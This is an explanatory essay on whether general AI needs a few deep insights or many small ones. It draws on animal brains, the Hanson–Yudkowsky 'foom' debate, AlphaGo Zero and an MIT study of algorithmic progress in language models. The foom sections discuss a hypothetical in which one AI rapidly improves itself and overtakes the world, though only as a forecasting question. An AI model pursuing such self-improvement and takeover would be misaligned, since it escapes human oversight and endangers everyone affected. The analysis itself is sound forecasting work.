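If extra copies of the same structures increase intelligence, animals with larger brains should be cleverer. Salamon and colleagues cite studies from 1993 to 2007 that found this pattern among rats, among people and across species. The 2007 study found that overall brain size predicted cognitive ability across non-human primates better than a measure that adjusts for body size.

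This is only moderate evidence for a simple design. A correlation among people does not show that larger brains cause higher test scores, because good childhood nutrition, for example, could improve both. Brain size also predicts ability less well across distantly related species. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours, while crows can solve difficult puzzles with brains of around ten grams. A larger brain seems to help most when the rest of the design stays the same.

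Salamon and colleagues, citing reviews from 2004 and 2005, say that complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (which include octopuses), corvids (crows and their relatives), parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a flatworm. Salamon and colleagues infer that complex learning evolves relatively easily once an animal has a simple nervous system.

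However, most of these cases are not fully independent. Byrnes notes that the early ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals probably already had a three-layer cortex. Crows, parrots, elephants and primates may therefore have improved a learning system they all inherited. Octopuses are much better evidence of a separate origin.

Intelligence may be complex even if it evolved more than once. Octopuses and people independently evolved similar eyes, each with a lens, a retina and muscles to move it. The same set of learning mechanisms could likewise have evolved more than once because each mechanism was useful.

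Salamon and colleagues add a complication from Robin Hanson. The first nervous systems may have required a coincidence that never happens on most planets with life. Nobody would be around to notice on those planets, so the fact that nervous systems evolved here does not show that they were likely to. This doubt does not apply to the evolution of intelligence in octopuses and crows, because people could have existed without it.

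### Instincts and training signals

Zador's main argument is that animals depend much less on clever learning than AI researchers assume. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. The genome's small size does not rule out such innate abilities. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) uses artificial neural networks to study how a comparatively simple genome could specify circuits that work with minimal learning.

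Instincts also help animals learn. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, and then learn to recognise individuals. Zador calls the innate part a scaffolding for rapid learning. If he is right, someone who copied only the brain's learning rule would miss much of what makes the brain work so well.

Byrnes agrees that instincts are important but places them in a different part of the brain. He estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, is useless until it has learned something. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, which lie deep in the brain, work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run away.

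Tests on newborns should be able to settle this, but they are hard to interpret. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph claim that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns who stick out their tongues are imitating an adult or just reacting to something interesting, since flashing lights also make them do it. By three months, a baby has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

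Even if Byrnes is right about where instincts are, the learning part of the brain needs signals that tell it what to learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay about his theory, gives the example of squirrels that learn to bury nuts and humans who learn to deceive each other. Their learning systems have largely the same structure, but evolution gave them different rewards. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send different signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found that disproportionately many of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put most of its special-purpose design there.

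So the brain may combine a simple learning algorithm with many specialized training signals. If it does, whether a few insights would be enough to build AGI depends on how many of those signals an artificial system would need. It could do without those that serve one animal's way of life, such as a squirrel's interest in acorns. But evolution also made play, exploration and company rewarding, and an AI might need some equivalent of these to learn as widely as a child does.

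### Upbringing

A human brain also needs years of help from other people. One critic of Byrnes estimated that a brain needs 5 to 15 years of training before it can do much reasoning or science, and said that he knew of no brilliant people who had been feral children. This weakens Byrnes's fifth premise. If a correct model of the cortex would look unimpressive without years of training, then unimpressive simulations do not prove that the theories behind them are wrong.

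Byrnes responded by changing his wording to say that a correct theory "could" be turned into a capable simulation, given suitable training and enough speed. He still thinks the training would be easy to arrange, perhaps with some simulated environments and free access to the internet. He also points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy and created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. This is strong evidence that brains don't only absorb what others teach them. But the children created the language together, so their case does not show what a single brain would achieve alone.

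### Has machine learning already found it?

Another critic thinks that AI researchers have already discovered most of what the cortex does. He quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". He also observes that several different network designs perform about as well as transformers. He takes this to suggest that the exact design matters little and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the designs might all share the same limitation.

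Some neuroscience supports the critic. In *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* (2025), Nejad, Anastasiades and colleagues propose that the cortex learns by prediction, as language models do. In their computer model, one group of layers receives slightly delayed information from the senses and predicts what will arrive next, while a deeper layer receives the new information directly. Any mismatch between the prediction and the new information changes the connections, which should improve the next prediction.

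Nejad and colleagues tested the model on striped patterns that stayed still or rotated by 18 degrees. A simple decoder could read the next pattern from the model's predictions with 93% accuracy. The model's learning rule also resembled changes that earlier experimenters had measured in real synapses. Rui Ponte Costa, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the layered cortex may be purpose-built for the kind of learning behind today's most advanced AI.

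Byrnes could reasonably call this another toy model, since predicting stripes and handwritten digits is far from inventing science. Antikythera's *Ourselves* also notes that real neurons send brief pulses and are far more complicated than artificial ones, and that brains probably do not use backpropagation, the usual method for working out how each connection contributed to an error. But Nejad and colleagues found that their model could still learn to predict when its error signals travelled back through random connections, so the brain may not need exact backpropagation. If prediction is the cortex's main principle, the brain is still evidence that a fairly simple general learner exists, but it gives much less reason to think that the central insight is missing.

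## Why did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about the number of insights?

Theorems and evidence from brains don't settle how many insights are missing. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about that number in late 2008 on a blog they shared. Their posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011 make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

"Foom" was their word for a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Yudkowsky expected something like this. Hanson thought it possible but unlikely, although he agreed that machines would eventually do most mental work and that the economy might then grow much faster. His main disagreement was over "locality", or whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

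The number of insights matters because ideas spread between teams. In 2011 Hanson imagined a team and its rivals each having thirty insights that the other side lacked. These insights spread in both directions, so nobody gets far ahead. If only one insight matters, one team will probably have it for a time while the others don't.

### Architecture and content

Hanson defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its small modular features. In a city, the street plan is architecture and a bakery is content, because a bakery can open or close without anyone rebuilding the streets. Content in his sense includes both facts, such as the capital of France, and the many habits that direct a mind's attention to the right things.

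Hanson compared intelligence to New York. The city's roads and subway lines are badly placed, but few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert, because New York's value comes from the many people doing specific things in it. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with one design and one function.

Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and he planned to use such tools to build better tools. If a few key insights were enough, his team should have raced ahead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied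 that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the team's ability to invent, since a better mouse does not make its inventor much better at having ideas.

Hanson also relied on economists' research into innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements. He allowed for a few large insights, and guessed that the breadth of insights follows something like a power law, with many narrow ones and a few broad ones. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave the example of the best locomotives since about 1800, whose biggest jumps in speed or energy efficiency make up only a small share of the total improvement. But that record begins when locomotives already existed, so it doesn't show how much of the progress toward the first one came in large jumps. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2011, when he said he expected very large insights before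 an AI finished its first burst of self-improvement, and small gains afterward.

What Hanson saw in nine years as an AI researcher supported the same view. In his experience, new architectures were mostly rearrangements of old ones, and the systems had too little content. Hanson and Yudkowsky both admired Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. Eurisko's progress petered out, and Lenat concluded that it knew too little to keep improving. So in his next project, Cyc, people typed in facts and rules about the everyday world by hand.

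### Twenty doublings

In "Wrapping Up", a post from December 2008, Hanson considered a case with twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so gives it just enough extra power to find the next. Together they multiply effectiveness by 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. Hanson judged this "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world.

Hanson explained why in a comment a few days later. He measured a system by everything it can do, roughly as one would measure economic output. With about 10<sup>10</sup> people in the world, a system that could take over would have to be about 10<sup>10</sup> times as capable as one person. A system that started at the level of one person and became a million times better would only match a large city. Hanson expected a system to start far below one person. Matching the world would take about 33 doublings from one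 person's ability, or about 43 from a thousandth of it.

Yudkowsky rejected this way of measuring. He said that four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human, and that six billion people are not six billion times as smart as one. If better minds are worth much more than extra minds, twenty doublings might be plenty. Hanson's conclusion depends on how many extra minds one better mind is worth, and neither of them had a way to measure that.

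How hard each insight is to find also matters. Suppose the first takes a year, all twenty are equally hard, and a system that is twice as effective works twice as fast. The second then takes six months, the third three months, and all twenty take less than two years. If each insight is instead twice as hard as the one before, each takes a year and all twenty take twenty years, which would give other teams plenty of time to copy the early ones.

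Yudkowsky's scenario depends on insights that are both powerful and close together. Hanson ended his argument by asking, "What evidence is there for a dense sequence of powerful architectural AI insights?" He also asked whether natural selection had ever produced such a sequence. Yudkowsky's best candidate was the rapid change from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans. Hanson thought this was a single gain, the ability to build up culture, and asked how many more like it there could be.

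### Why Yudkowsky expected large insights

The day after "Wrapping Up" appeared, Yudkowsky restated the issue as how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. He wrote that he had worn himself out trying to understand why he believed his own answer.

Yudkowsky gave calculus as an example of an insight, which made many problems easier to solve. To show how evolution can miss an insight, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, then the ability to add six to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything the creatures meet, so general addition would no longer give them any advantage. A person who understands addition, by contrast, can add any numbers without learning each case separately. If Yudkowsky was right, AI researchers might need fewer special tricks than the brain uses, even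 if the brain is full of them.

Yudkowsky also thought that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, rather than having a lot of knowledge. He believed this ability comes mostly from a system's architecture, and that architecture consists mostly of deep insights. His main example of a deep insight was the Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl extended from probabilities to causes. Because this part of intelligence had turned out to be so orderly, he expected other parts to be orderly too.

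Finally, Yudkowsky pointed to the brain's obvious flaws. Many people fail simple logic puzzles, such as choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule about what is on their two sides. He took such failures as a sign that a better design could go far beyond human ability. Hanson answered that someone who can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy may still have no idea how to make a car. He later added that some mistakes may be a side effect of thinking quickly and with few resources. Hanson's reply is convincing on the number of insights. Flaws suggest that the brain's design could be improved, but the improvements might take a thousand small repairs rather than a few insights.

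Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on what the question was in the comments under one of Yudkowsky's posts. Hanson wrote that some systems are just a mass of details, and that anyone hoping for powerful insights has to ask how many insights AI needs and how often they occur. He thought the record so far was not encouraging. In his reply, Yudkowsky distinguished the question of whether compact insights exist from the question of whether people will find them in a reasonable time, and in how large a group.

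Yudkowsky was right to separate the two questions, but his scenario requires both that a few compact insights are enough and that a small team finds them before anyone else. Suppose a forecaster gives the first claim a 60% chance and the second a 20% chance if the first is true. The chance of both is then 12%. Most of Yudkowsky's arguments in 2008 supported the first claim, while most of Hanson's evidence from the history of technology was about the second.

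### The 2011 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky met in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, where Yudkowsky finally gave a count. He compared what a standard encyclopedia of cognitive science already explained with what it left unexplained, and asked how many more insights the size of Pearl's would fill the gap. He estimated about ten: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He admitted this was more intuition than calculation.

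Later in the evening, Yudkowsky said that "one or two" insights would do. Hanson had just said that a machine in someone's basement would need a great many architectural insights to outcompete the world. So "one or two" was how many it might take to put one project decisively ahead, while Yudkowsky's earlier estimate of ten was how many researchers still had to discover to build a mind.

Yudkowsky also noted that a laptop's processor ran at about two billion cycles a second, compared with about 200 for a neuron. Hanson replied that everyone else would have fast machines in their basements too. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued more generally that the advantages of silicon and self-rewriting code did not count as insights in his sense, because every team would have them.

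They also disagreed about whether a "master trick" for producing knowledge could exist. Yudkowsky gave science as an example, because the experimental method worked in both chemistry and biology. Hanson replied in his post that people had probably tried similar methods many times before, and that science took off only when enough of those people were communicating. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but Hanson doubted that this reveals a special design. The pattern could arise, for example, if people who are clever in one way tend to have children with people who are clever in another.

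The audience voted on whether the first group to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of its new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued that it would. His side led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and trailed by 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

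### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Yudkowsky said this confirmed his side. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that a Go program is like a single firm's product, which one clever innovation can transform. An AI that could do nearly every job would be more like a nation, he said, and nations grow much more steadily than firms because they combine the work of many teams.

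Hanson asked anyone who thought AI was different to collect data on software innovations and show that some broad and important kind of software improves in unusually large steps. A commenter offered a small example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 rating points in a year, enough to score about 91% against its earlier version. Two changes were worth 80 points each, together about 40% of the gain, while a few were worth 25 to 35 and many were small. That progress was fairly lumpy, but Hanson expected lumps in narrow products like this one.

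The next year DeepMind produced a stronger and simpler program, AlphaGo Zero. It had one neural network where AlphaGo had two, and it learned without human games or handmade descriptions of Go positions. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any human. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that Hanson's view should have ruled out such a result. He took that view to imply that centuries of human Go knowledge were the valuable content, but the program improved when its designers discarded that knowledge, and it needed no market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, computer Go had gone from nowhere near professional level to far above it, without an AI improving its own design.

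Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He thought events had turned out more extreme than his own position.

Hanson answered that programmers already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and still expected broad software to need complicated combinations of them. He also argued that one big advance should change our view of AI no more than one big earthquake changes our view of earthquakes in general, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a single case should count for more when the record is short, and nobody had a record of progress towards general intelligence comparable to seismologists' long record of earthquakes.

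The better objection is that Go is unusually easy to practise. A computer can be given the exact rules, play millions of games and check who won each one, so it can replace human content with its own. Nobody can simulate medicine or business so exactly. Even DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, in which players cannot see the whole map, started by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a simple learner can do without human knowledge when practice is easy and success is clear, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

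### Can citations show how lumpy a field is?

In 2018 Hanson proposed another test on his blog, Overcoming Bias. If machine learning advances in unusually large steps, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. A review in *Science* had reported that citations follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. In every field, most papers get few citations and a few get many. Hanson expected recent machine learning to follow much the same curve, but he did not check this.

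Even if he was right, the result would be weak evidence about the size of discoveries. The same review found that papers that already have many citations attract more, so the shared curve could come mostly from how researchers choose what to cite. Hanson himself also noted that citations might depend on a discovery's rank in its field rather than its size. If the best idea in one field doubles performance and the best idea in another improves it by 1%, both could get the same share of citations in their fields.

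Hanson's readers also objected. One pointed out on Overcoming Bias that nearly all citations come from universities, while companies have good reasons to keep their most valuable advances secret. Another compared AI to the first nuclear bomb, which required many small improvements. None of them produced any explosive yield until they were combined, when the yield jumped from zero to 22 kilotons. A field could therefore have an ordinary pattern of citations and still produce a sudden result.

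In the 2019 interview, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was no bigger than others in the past 70 years of computing. He still expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, and perhaps several. He said he might change his mind if someone showed him innovations that greatly changed a system's performance, or important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

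### How their predictions turned out

The predictions about Cyc are the easiest to score. In 2008, Hanson thought Lenat's approach was promising. Yudkowsky thought almost everything in Cyc was empty, because the program could link the word "apple" to other words without knowing anything about apples. He suggested replacing all the English names in such a program with random strings to see what it could still do. Yudkowsky was right, since today's leading AI models learned from ordinary text and use nothing from Cyc.

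Hanson predicted the role of compute better than Yudkowsky did. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time. Perhaps some undiscovered program could do this, but the progress since then has relied on far more compute. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet succeeded largely because its designers used graphics chips to make it much bigger. For most of the next decade, the compute in large training runs doubled about every six months. Hanson had said in 2011 that most AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets researchers apply old methods "more vigorously". That describes this period well, although measured gains in efficiency suggest that better methods also helped a lot.

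Hanson was also mostly right that AI designs would converge. Yudkowsky concluded from the incompatible AI projects of 2008 that one project's improvements would be of little use to others. Since then, developers have adopted the transformer for text, images and speech, so a better transformer can help in all three. Yudkowsky has a point about finished models, however, because combining what two of them have learned is hard unless they share much of their training, and companies often train new models from scratch. Developers commonly get around this by training one model on another's answers.

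The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view is that one system can do so much. He later said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than he had argued it would, so reality was again further from Hanson's position than his own view was. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), Hanson had distinguished the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks, which is high when one system handles many tasks together. Language models make tasks look very lumpy, because the same network can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, although nobody built a separate part for each. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that intelligence consists mainly of many tools that are not fully general. His estimate of a century or more also now looks much too long.

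However, Yudkowsky had not clearly predicted this in 2008. He deserves credit for expecting general learners, since he thought a machine able to do biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. But that was a prediction about breadth, and believing that few insights were missing did not commit him to a simple design. He was also dismissive of neural networks, which language models are built on, and his favourite example of a deep insight, the Bayesian network, is not how those models work.

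Language models also depend heavily on human-made content. Their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written and choose the mixture carefully. This fits Hanson's claim in 2008 that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". But Yudkowsky had listed "a huge pool of e-data" among an AI's sources that year, and in 2011 he described a machine that would absorb what it needed from the internet. He was wrong about the amount, at least for the systems built so far. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person, but language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hanson did not foresee that a general learning method could pick up so much content with so little work by hand.

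No single project has overtaken the world, and several companies have models of similar ability, as Hanson would have expected. But this doesn't yet refute Yudkowsky's scenario, because that scenario starts only when an AI can improve itself strongly and repeatedly.

Yudkowsky's estimate of ten insights is too vague to score because he and Hanson never agreed on what counts as one insight. The transformer could count as one insight on the scale of Pearl's or as a bundle of smaller ones. Hanson said in 2011 that a million little pieces were really content, whatever Yudkowsky called them. With such a flexible definition, almost any history of AI could fit either view. To settle the matter, someone would have to list the individual changes behind a broad AI system and measure how much each one contributed, as the Arimaa programmers did for their game.

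## Has progress in language models come from a few ideas or many?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to list the ideas behind progress in language models. They put older parts back into small models and measured how much the newer parts had helped. They concluded that two changes account for most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. However, one of these changes corrected a mistake and the other combined several ideas, so the number of ideas isn't clearly two.

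### Compute-equivalent gain

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and a new one needs 25, the gain is 4. Researchers usually call the growth of this factor "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the name is a bit misleading, because better training data can also produce the gain.

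Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling about every eight months. Training compute grew about ten million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better algorithms did.

That total is compatible with either side of the dispute. Fourteen ideas that each doubled efficiency would multiply it by 16,384, which is not far off, and 105 ideas that each improved it by 10% would multiply it by about 22,000. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires testing the ideas separately.

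### The two changes

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (short for "long short-term memory"). An LSTM reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Suppose it has to continue "The keys that the man in the red coat dropped". The next word should be "were" rather than "was" because "keys" is plural, and to predict this, the LSTM must have kept that fact in its summary for eight words.

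A transformer can access "keys" directly through attention, a calculation of how much each earlier token matters for the current one. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at the same time, which suits graphics chips, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order.

The other change was in how developers use their compute. With a fixed amount, they can train a bigger network on less text or a smaller network on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the network bigger. A developer with ten times the compute would make the network about 5.4 times bigger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and used this rule to train a model called Chinchilla. Kaplan's team was wrong partly because it studied small networks and did not count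 all of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Replacing one part at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. In each test, called an ablation, they replaced one part with an older version and measured how much compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss measures how badly a network predicts text, and at 5.3 a network typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200.

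Most of the newer parts helped only a little:

- Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. Doing it before each attention step rather than after gave a gain of 1.87.
- AdamW, a newer optimiser, gave a gain of 1.67 over an older one.
- A newer way of representing the order of tokens gave 1.44.
- A newer activation function, which transforms the numbers between layers, gave 1.17.
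- Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains implied. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, and got a factor of 21.7. But when they compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the gain was a factor of 7.9. For four parts that developers had changed since the first transformer, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33.

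They compare this to cars. A Ford Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it do not fit. Anyone who compared the old and new engines in a modern car would overestimate how much the new engine had improved cars. Similarly, a long list of published improvements can look much more valuable than it is if the inventors tested each one separately.

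Other studies supplied rough figures for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could not easily test: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76, or about 1/290 of the earlier estimate of 22,000.

### A gain that grows with compute

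To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes. Their results fit the formula

loss = 1.9 + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

where C is compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the rest of the loss by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

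Because of this small difference, the transformer's advantage grows with compute. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. At the compute levels of 2017, the formula gives a factor of about 77. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, one whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. The later refinements are not, at least as a group, because a transformer without them had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

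Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. Because gains multiply, the fairest way to divide them is to count doublings, which is the same as using a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
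| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The top two rows make up 88% of the doublings. An earlier version of the paper, which *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises, gave 91% for the higher compute levels of 2025.

The two rows are not really independent discoveries. The calculation assumes that developers lost part of the transformer's benefit by first training with Kaplan's rule, then regained it in 2022. Without that mistake, the calculation would credit the transformer with both factors, a gain of about 1,300-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that builds on the MIT results, also treats the 2022 change as correcting a mistake. On this reading, a single new design produced most of the gain.

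A factor of 6.5 still separates 3,360 from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the gap. The gap may also not exist. They cite a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill, who argues that estimates like the earlier one may be about ten times too high, because the models with the best algorithms also tended to use the most compute.

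### Progress without new ideas

Measured algorithmic progress can continue without new discoveries if an old idea becomes more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. But the company makes no measured progress relative to an ordinary transformer, because its model is always twice as efficient as that baseline.

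The historical rise in efficiency may be partly a result of growing compute. Compute in notable training runs grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, which alone would have steadily increased the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A smooth rise in efficiency therefore does not necessarily mean that a steady supply of insights produced it, or that it would continue if compute stopped growing.

Important ideas are also hard to recognise when their gains depend on scale. A researcher who sees a gain of 7.9 in a tiny model has little reason to expect a gain of 352 in a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better. So a missing insight could already be published but not yet tested with enough compute. This is a problem for Carmack's hope that a small group could develop general intelligence, because such a group might have the right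 idea and see only an ordinary improvement.

### How reliable is the 88%?

The weakest part of the calculation is the extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. The fitted curves begin at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, and the 2023 figure is more than a million times larger.

Over such a distance, a small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger and 25% smaller. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the curve fixed to their measurements at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, and from 17 to over two million when they changed the exponent without fixing the curve to any measurement. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more secure than the total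 of 3,360.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers well at different sizes, but have published little about how to do this for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings might improve how LSTMs scale. They note that researchers long believed an older optimiser was much worse for transformers, until others found settings that almost closed the gap.

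Other choices in the experiments probably made the transformer's advantage look too small. The networks processed only 128 tokens at a time, and direct access to earlier tokens should be more useful in longer texts. Counting operations also ignores how much faster transformers run than LSTMs on graphics chips, so an LSTM that needed the same number of operations could still take far longer to train.

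Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, which may be their most important omission. Most of the older web datasets they cite are within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, but the creators of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. The revised paper also cites "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data", a September 2026 article by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han. If they are right, much of the recent progress came from choosing, cleaning and writing text. This work can involve general ideas, but it also includes many decisions about particular kinds of text, and those decisions are closer to what Hanson called content.

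### The case for many small ideas

The best evidence that progress has come from many ideas is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small transformer to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on the same hardware. By early 2025, participants had cut the training time about 15-fold with 21 separate innovations, and they have set faster records since. The innovations affected nearly every part of the system, including the optimiser, the attention layers, the numerical precision and the version of the programming library. If all 21 had been equally valuable, each would have cut the time by about 12%. Hanson predicted this pattern of many small contributions.

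The contest results can be reconciled with the MIT finding that four refinements of the transformer gave a combined gain of only 1.33. The contest measures time, so it rewards code that uses the chips better, while Gundlach and colleagues count operations. Participants could also use ideas that came too late for the MIT study. And the contest avoids the Model T problem, because a new idea has to improve a system that already contains the earlier ones.

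However, the contest starts with a transformer, just as Hanson's record of locomotive speeds starts with a locomotive, so it provides little evidence about how large the step to the first transformer was. Participants also have a strong reason to look for small changes, since a radically different design would probably lose at first to one that others had tuned for months. Progress seems to include both a few large steps and many small ones, and the small ones can add up to a lot within an existing design.

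### What counts as one idea?

Most of the transformer's parts were older than the 2017 paper that introduced it, so it looks like one idea only if we start counting there. Researchers had added attention to translation networks in 2014. Residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, became popular through image recognition in 2015. Layer normalisation followed in 2016. The Adam optimiser, which developers used to train transformers, dated from 2014. The main new step in 2017 was to remove the running summary of the text that recurrent networks kept, and rely on attention instead.

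Each of these takes only a few sentences to state and helps with many tasks, so each is an insight in the sense used here. The transformer and its training method therefore contain at least five insights, although someone who counts complete designs would count one.

The MIT experiments can't show how much of the gain came from each change. Gundlach and colleagues varied the type and position of the normalisation but never removed it completely, and they never removed only attention or only the residual connections. They trained the LSTMs with AdamW too, so the factor of 352 excludes the benefit of a better optimiser. It reflects the combined effect of the other changes, which may have been much less useful separately. If two parts work only in combination, there is no correct way to divide the gain between them.

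Counting ideas can still be useful despite this ambiguity, but a forecaster has to use the same unit for the past and the future. Suppose she thinks AI lacks one more idea "like the transformer". If she means a complete design, she should ask how long it took to find and combine all of the transformer's parts, which was much longer than the work on the 2017 paper took. If she means a single part, such as residual connections, she can expect it sooner, but she should also expect it to achieve less.

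### Progress since 2023

The MIT study ends just before a major change in how developers train language models. They now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This method produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's index of capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time these models were emerging.

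Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more compute in the first stage of training, though these models also use more compute for each answer. That would be 3.3 doublings of compute, more than the gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's. Reinforcement learning is decades old, so its success with language models could count as either a third big insight or a new use of an old one.

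Developers have also kept finding scale-dependent innovations. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes three improvements by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a strong model with relatively little compute. These were a more efficient form of attention, a mixture-of-experts design and the use of less precise numbers where possible. The most valuable innovations worked best at large scale, which supports the MIT view that scale matters but weakens the idea that only one or two such innovations exist. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but they accept that the gain from newer versions may depend on scale.

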